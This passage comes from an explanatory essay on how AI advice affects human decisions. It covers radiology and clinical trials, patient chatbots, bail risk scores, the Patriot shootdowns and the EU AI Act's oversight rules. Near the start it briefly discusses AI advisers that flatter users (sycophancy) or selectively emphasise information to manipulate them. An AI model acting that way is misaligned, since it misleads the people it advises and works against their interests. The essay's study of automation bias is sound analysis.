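The three would probably treat the bank's first layout differently. Highlighting a fund's best years is selective emphasis, which the Model Spec warns against, at least where the agenda is the model's own. It would fail Anthropic's test if the adviser would not want to tell customers why it left out the bad years. Article 5 might not apply, because the customer's loss may be too small to count as significant harm and the Act does not treat ordinary lawful advertising as manipulation in itself. Ordinary sycophancy would also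 be difficult to bring under Article 5. A user who becomes less willing to apologise to a friend is worse off, but a court might not consider that significant harm.

The law is backed by fines for prohibited practices of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The company documents state what developers want from their models, but training only partly achieves it. In Batista and Griffiths' study, people who used an ordinary chatbot running on an OpenAI model did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses.

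Proving a breach of Article 5 would require evidence of what people would have chosen without the manipulation. A company can get this evidence by randomly assigning users to different versions of its adviser, as many companies already do to increase sales. A regulator could ask for the results and compare what each version earned the company with what it cost users.

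## Evidence from medicine, courts and the military

Testing an AI adviser on past cases is much cheaper than watching people use it, so hospitals and courts often know how accurate a system is but not how it affects decisions. Most research on that effect comes from laboratory experiments, in which professionals judge old or invented cases and the AI may make far more mistakes than a working product would. A few trials have taken place in clinics and courtrooms.

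### Wrong suggestions in radiology

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports how often they gave the right score:

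| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 cases (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions were right in 70% of these cases, so all but the most experienced radiologists would have done better by copying every one. Those radiologists rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and still missed most of the errors. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it cannot show how much the wrong ones lowered accuracy compared with working alone. A 30% error rate would also be unusually high for a product. If the suggestions had been wrong 5% of the time and the inexperienced radiologists had treated them the same way, they would have been right in 77% of cases.

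In a smaller experiment, experience protected readers from the AI's false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers judge 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scans "unremarkable" 23% of the time, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both conditions. Each experience level had only three readers, but the result is plausible because the AI marked a particular place on the scan, which an expert could check quickly.

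### Why better predictions did not improve diagnoses

A more realistic experiment used a real AI system and paid professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays of past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

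The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet access to it did not improve their estimates on average, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. Clinical history, which the AI was not given, did bring their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

The average hides gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was unsure. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how each radiologist combined the two sources:

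ln(final odds) = b × ln(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × ln(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times as common its output is in patients with the condition as in those without it. Someone who combined independent evidence correctly would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own assessment (d = 1). The estimated weights were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition has a 20% probability, and the AI's output is ten times as common in patients who have it. The correct probability is about 71%, but a radiologist with these weights would say 35%.

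Giving too little weight to the AI's prediction wastes good evidence, but it cannot explain why the AI made some estimates worse. In the best-fitting model, radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This mistake can move an estimate in the wrong direction. For example, a radiologist might see a shadow that suggests a 50% chance of disease. If the AI usually gives 80% to ill patients with such a shadow and 40% to healthy ones, a prediction of 40% should lower the radiologist's estimate. But if only 10% of all patients have the disease, 40% seems high, and a radiologist who overlooks that the prediction is based partly on the same shadow will raise the estimate. Radiologists in the experiment raised their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although combining the evidence correctly would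 have lowered them on average.

Better instructions might not be enough to prevent this. The radiologists had already read about the AI's accuracy, seen 50 examples of its output and passed a comprehension test. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be better to send many more cases to a radiologist with AI help.

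### Explanations of a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians notice systematic errors. They gave 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause, and were right 73% of the time without AI. Some of the AI predictions came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, give a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Some came with a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

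| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps could have revealed the bias by highlighting areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, but they did not significantly reduce the harm. By these figures, predictions without heat maps would still raise average accuracy if clinicians saw biased advice in fewer than about one case in five. The harm would still fall on older patients, because they received all the biased advice.

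Explanations add little even when the model works well. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on 25 brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a heat map raised their accuracy to 88.5%, but the further gain was not statistically significant.

### Doctors with language models

These experiments used image classifiers. Language models can discuss a case, and doctors who consult them have often made better decisions. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to plan care for written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 working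 alone.

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) also found improvement. Fifty physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, made decisions and could revise them after consulting GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. But all the physicians used GPT-4, and the trial randomised only which patient they saw, so some of the gain could have come from thinking about the case again.

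*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial that planted errors in the advice, which neither of the earlier trials did. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all been trained in using AI. Half received correct recommendations on six cases, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. Physicians given only correct recommendations scored 84.9%, while those given some erroneous ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points.

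### Results from clinics

Field trials measure the effect of a whole workflow, with the AI system making errors at its normal rate. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool based on an OpenAI model that checked their notes during the visit. It interrupted them only for serious concerns and otherwise showed a green or yellow signal they could ignore, which avoids much of the alert fatigue seen in hospitals. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

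Patients in the two groups did not report significantly different outcomes. The reviewers judged written records, which the tool may have improved more than it improved the care. Penda also coached clinicians to use the tool, and OpenAI helped run the study. Even so, the study is better evidence about ordinary use than an experiment in which half the advice is wrong.

In the largest trial in breast screening, MASAI, people and AI had separate jobs. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on more than 100,000 Swedish women in the trial. In the standard screening group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sorted mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Radiologists in this group also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, with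 44% fewer readings and a similar rate of false alarms. Because the same group had both sorting and marks, the trial cannot separate their effects. Still, no one would have expected such a gain from Dratsch and colleagues' results alone.

### Patients who consult a chatbot

Patients have less medical knowledge than doctors for judging a chatbot's answer, and they also have to decide what to tell it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Each person read descriptions of medical problems, named conditions that could explain them, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

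When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who used the models, and was better at naming a relevant condition.

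In the conversation records, users often left out important symptoms, and more than half of 30 sampled conversations began with incomplete information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 70% of conversations, so about 25 percentage points of the fall from 95% to 34% occurred before users had a relevant condition to consider, and about 35 occurred afterwards. The models usually suggested several conditions, and users could not tell which one mattered.

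Small differences in wording also changed the models' advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in much the same way, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Testing with simulated patients instead of people can hide this problem. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) tested six models on 1,273 medical exam questions. Turning the questions into conversations with an ordinary simulated patient changed accuracy by no more than six percentage points. Accuracy fell markedly only when the simulated patient showed cognitive biases. A developer who tested a chatbot only with the ordinary patient would conclude that conversation has little effect on accuracy.

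Newer models have more medical knowledge than the three that Bean and colleagues tested, but those three could already name a relevant condition almost every time. A better adviser would ask about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned and recommend one clear course of action. To find out whether this works, developers have to test what people decide to do after getting the advice.

### When the AI is much more accurate

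Microsoft's study in *Science* in October 2026 found a much larger gap between AI and doctors than most earlier experiments had. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), its system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

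*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test. The doctor or AI began with a short summary of one of 304 cases, then asked questions and ordered tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file revealed only the information requested, and made up realistic results for tests missing from the file. Another model marked the diagnosis, accepting it if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one.

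The AI scored far higher than these doctors did working alone. This does not show how well a doctor reviewing its diagnoses would do, because that depends on how much the doctor's mistakes overlap with the AI's. With these scores, the best possible reviewer could reach anywhere from 83% to 100%.

If the errors were independent, 1,000 cases would divide as follows:

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both right | 299 |
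| Only the AI right | 531 |
| Only the doctor right | 61 |
| Both wrong | 109 |

A reviewing doctor could correct at most 61 of the AI's wrong diagnoses and could overturn as many as 531 correct ones. Even a doctor who corrected all 61 would lower overall accuracy if they also rejected more than about 11% of the correct diagnoses they disagreed with. If the doctor responded to advice as people did in Berger and colleagues' data, the calculation from the earlier section gives an accuracy of 53%, which is 17 points better than the doctor alone and 30 points worse than the AI. Doctors might defer more to a system with such a good record, but their review would then add less.

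*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies question whether a human reader and an AI tool will catch each other's mistakes. Having doctors review every diagnosis looks especially unpromising when the AI is much more accurate than they are. A doctor can still add a great deal by checking the information the AI was given. In Microsoft's test, the AI got an accurate answer to every question it asked, but real patients forget symptoms and records get mixed up. The doctor can also examine the patient, find out which risks they are willing to take, and stop a treatment that is going badly.

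The doctors in the study were also at a disadvantage because they worked alone, whereas specialists or teams normally handle such cases. A comparison with specialists would probably show a smaller gap, but it would still measure doctors and the system separately. So would a test on real records, like the one in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), in which an OpenAI model often outperformed doctors on cases that included past emergency patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation did not establish what happens to patients, and reports that a hospital study is planned. That study should compare doctors with the system, doctors without it and, where this is safe, the system's own diagnoses.

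### Judges and risk scores

A randomised trial in a Dane County, Wisconsin, court allows this three-way comparison. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases in which a judge decided whether to release an arrested person without cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses nine facts, such as age and past convictions, to rate the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime.

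A judge's decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody knows how a person who stayed in jail would have behaved if released. Randomising which cases come with the score avoids this problem, since the two groups should contain the same share of people who would misbehave. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 150 misbehave and 550 behave well. With it, the judge releases 720, of whom 155 misbehave and 565 behave well. The score leads to five more mistaken releases, but because 15 more people behave well after release, the judge has asked for cash bail unnecessarily in 15 fewer cases. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the judge makes ten fewer mistakes overall with the score.

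In the actual trial, seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The decisions would have been worse if they had been made by automatically following the assessment's recommendations or by using a language model instead of the judge.

Other courts may get the opposite result. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions elsewhere in the United States and estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. A court cannot tell whether its judges' overrides improve decisions just from knowing how accurate the algorithm is and that judges can override it.

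### The Patriot incidents

In air defence, the person supervising a system may have only seconds to disagree with it. The US Army's Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically or with an operator's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 by mistake, killing its pilot. Between these incidents, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, but nobody was hurt.

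Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examined the incidents in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and compared Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. They argue that operators of the two systems relied on automation differently largely because of each service's training and procedures. The Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the system, while the Navy expected its crews to take a more active part in decisions.

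That trust was especially dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered missile attacks. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the campaign and nine enemy ballistic missile attacks. If Patriot had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of the alarms an operator saw would have been false, even though the system was right about 99.99% of friendly flights.

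Automation bias was one of several causes. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, were missing some of their communications equipment. Greater human involvement does not guarantee safety. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people after misreading data that showed the plane climbing. These cases show how supervision can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds, because there is rarely an inquiry when a crew correctly holds its fire.

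### Human oversight in European law

The EU AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, but its rules on human oversight address the same problem in civilian life. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, including many AI medical devices and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

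- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as those in courts, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

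Article 14 addresses the right problem, but the evidence gives little reason to think awareness will solve it. The physicians in Pakistan had trained in using AI but were still less accurate when its recommendations contained errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes clinicians who followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after learning the system was unreliable. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment passed a test on the AI tool and then combined its predictions with their own incorrectly. As Buçinca told Harvard SEAS, many regulations, including the AI Act, assume that adding a human decision-maker will reduce errors.

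The power to override also helps only if the overseer can recognise which cases to override. The judge in Dane County apparently could, but most judges in the other study could not. Interface steps such as cognitive forcing could help meet Article 14, but they also make users reject some good advice.

The article sets stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely from faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, both people know that the system has found a match, so a wrong match can mislead both. In Berger and colleagues' confirmation tree, neither person sees the AI's answer.

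The clinics in Nairobi and the Swedish screening programme suggest that human oversight can work, but in both places people had specific tasks and researchers measured the results. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and open to effective oversight, but it does not explicitly require a test of the decisions people make with them. A developer could run such a test by having the same professionals judge cases with and without the system, including cases it is known to get wrong, and comparing both sets of results with the system's own. If the system did best alone, requiring a person to approve each output would add errors, and the overseer would be more useful checking that the system had the right patient's records.
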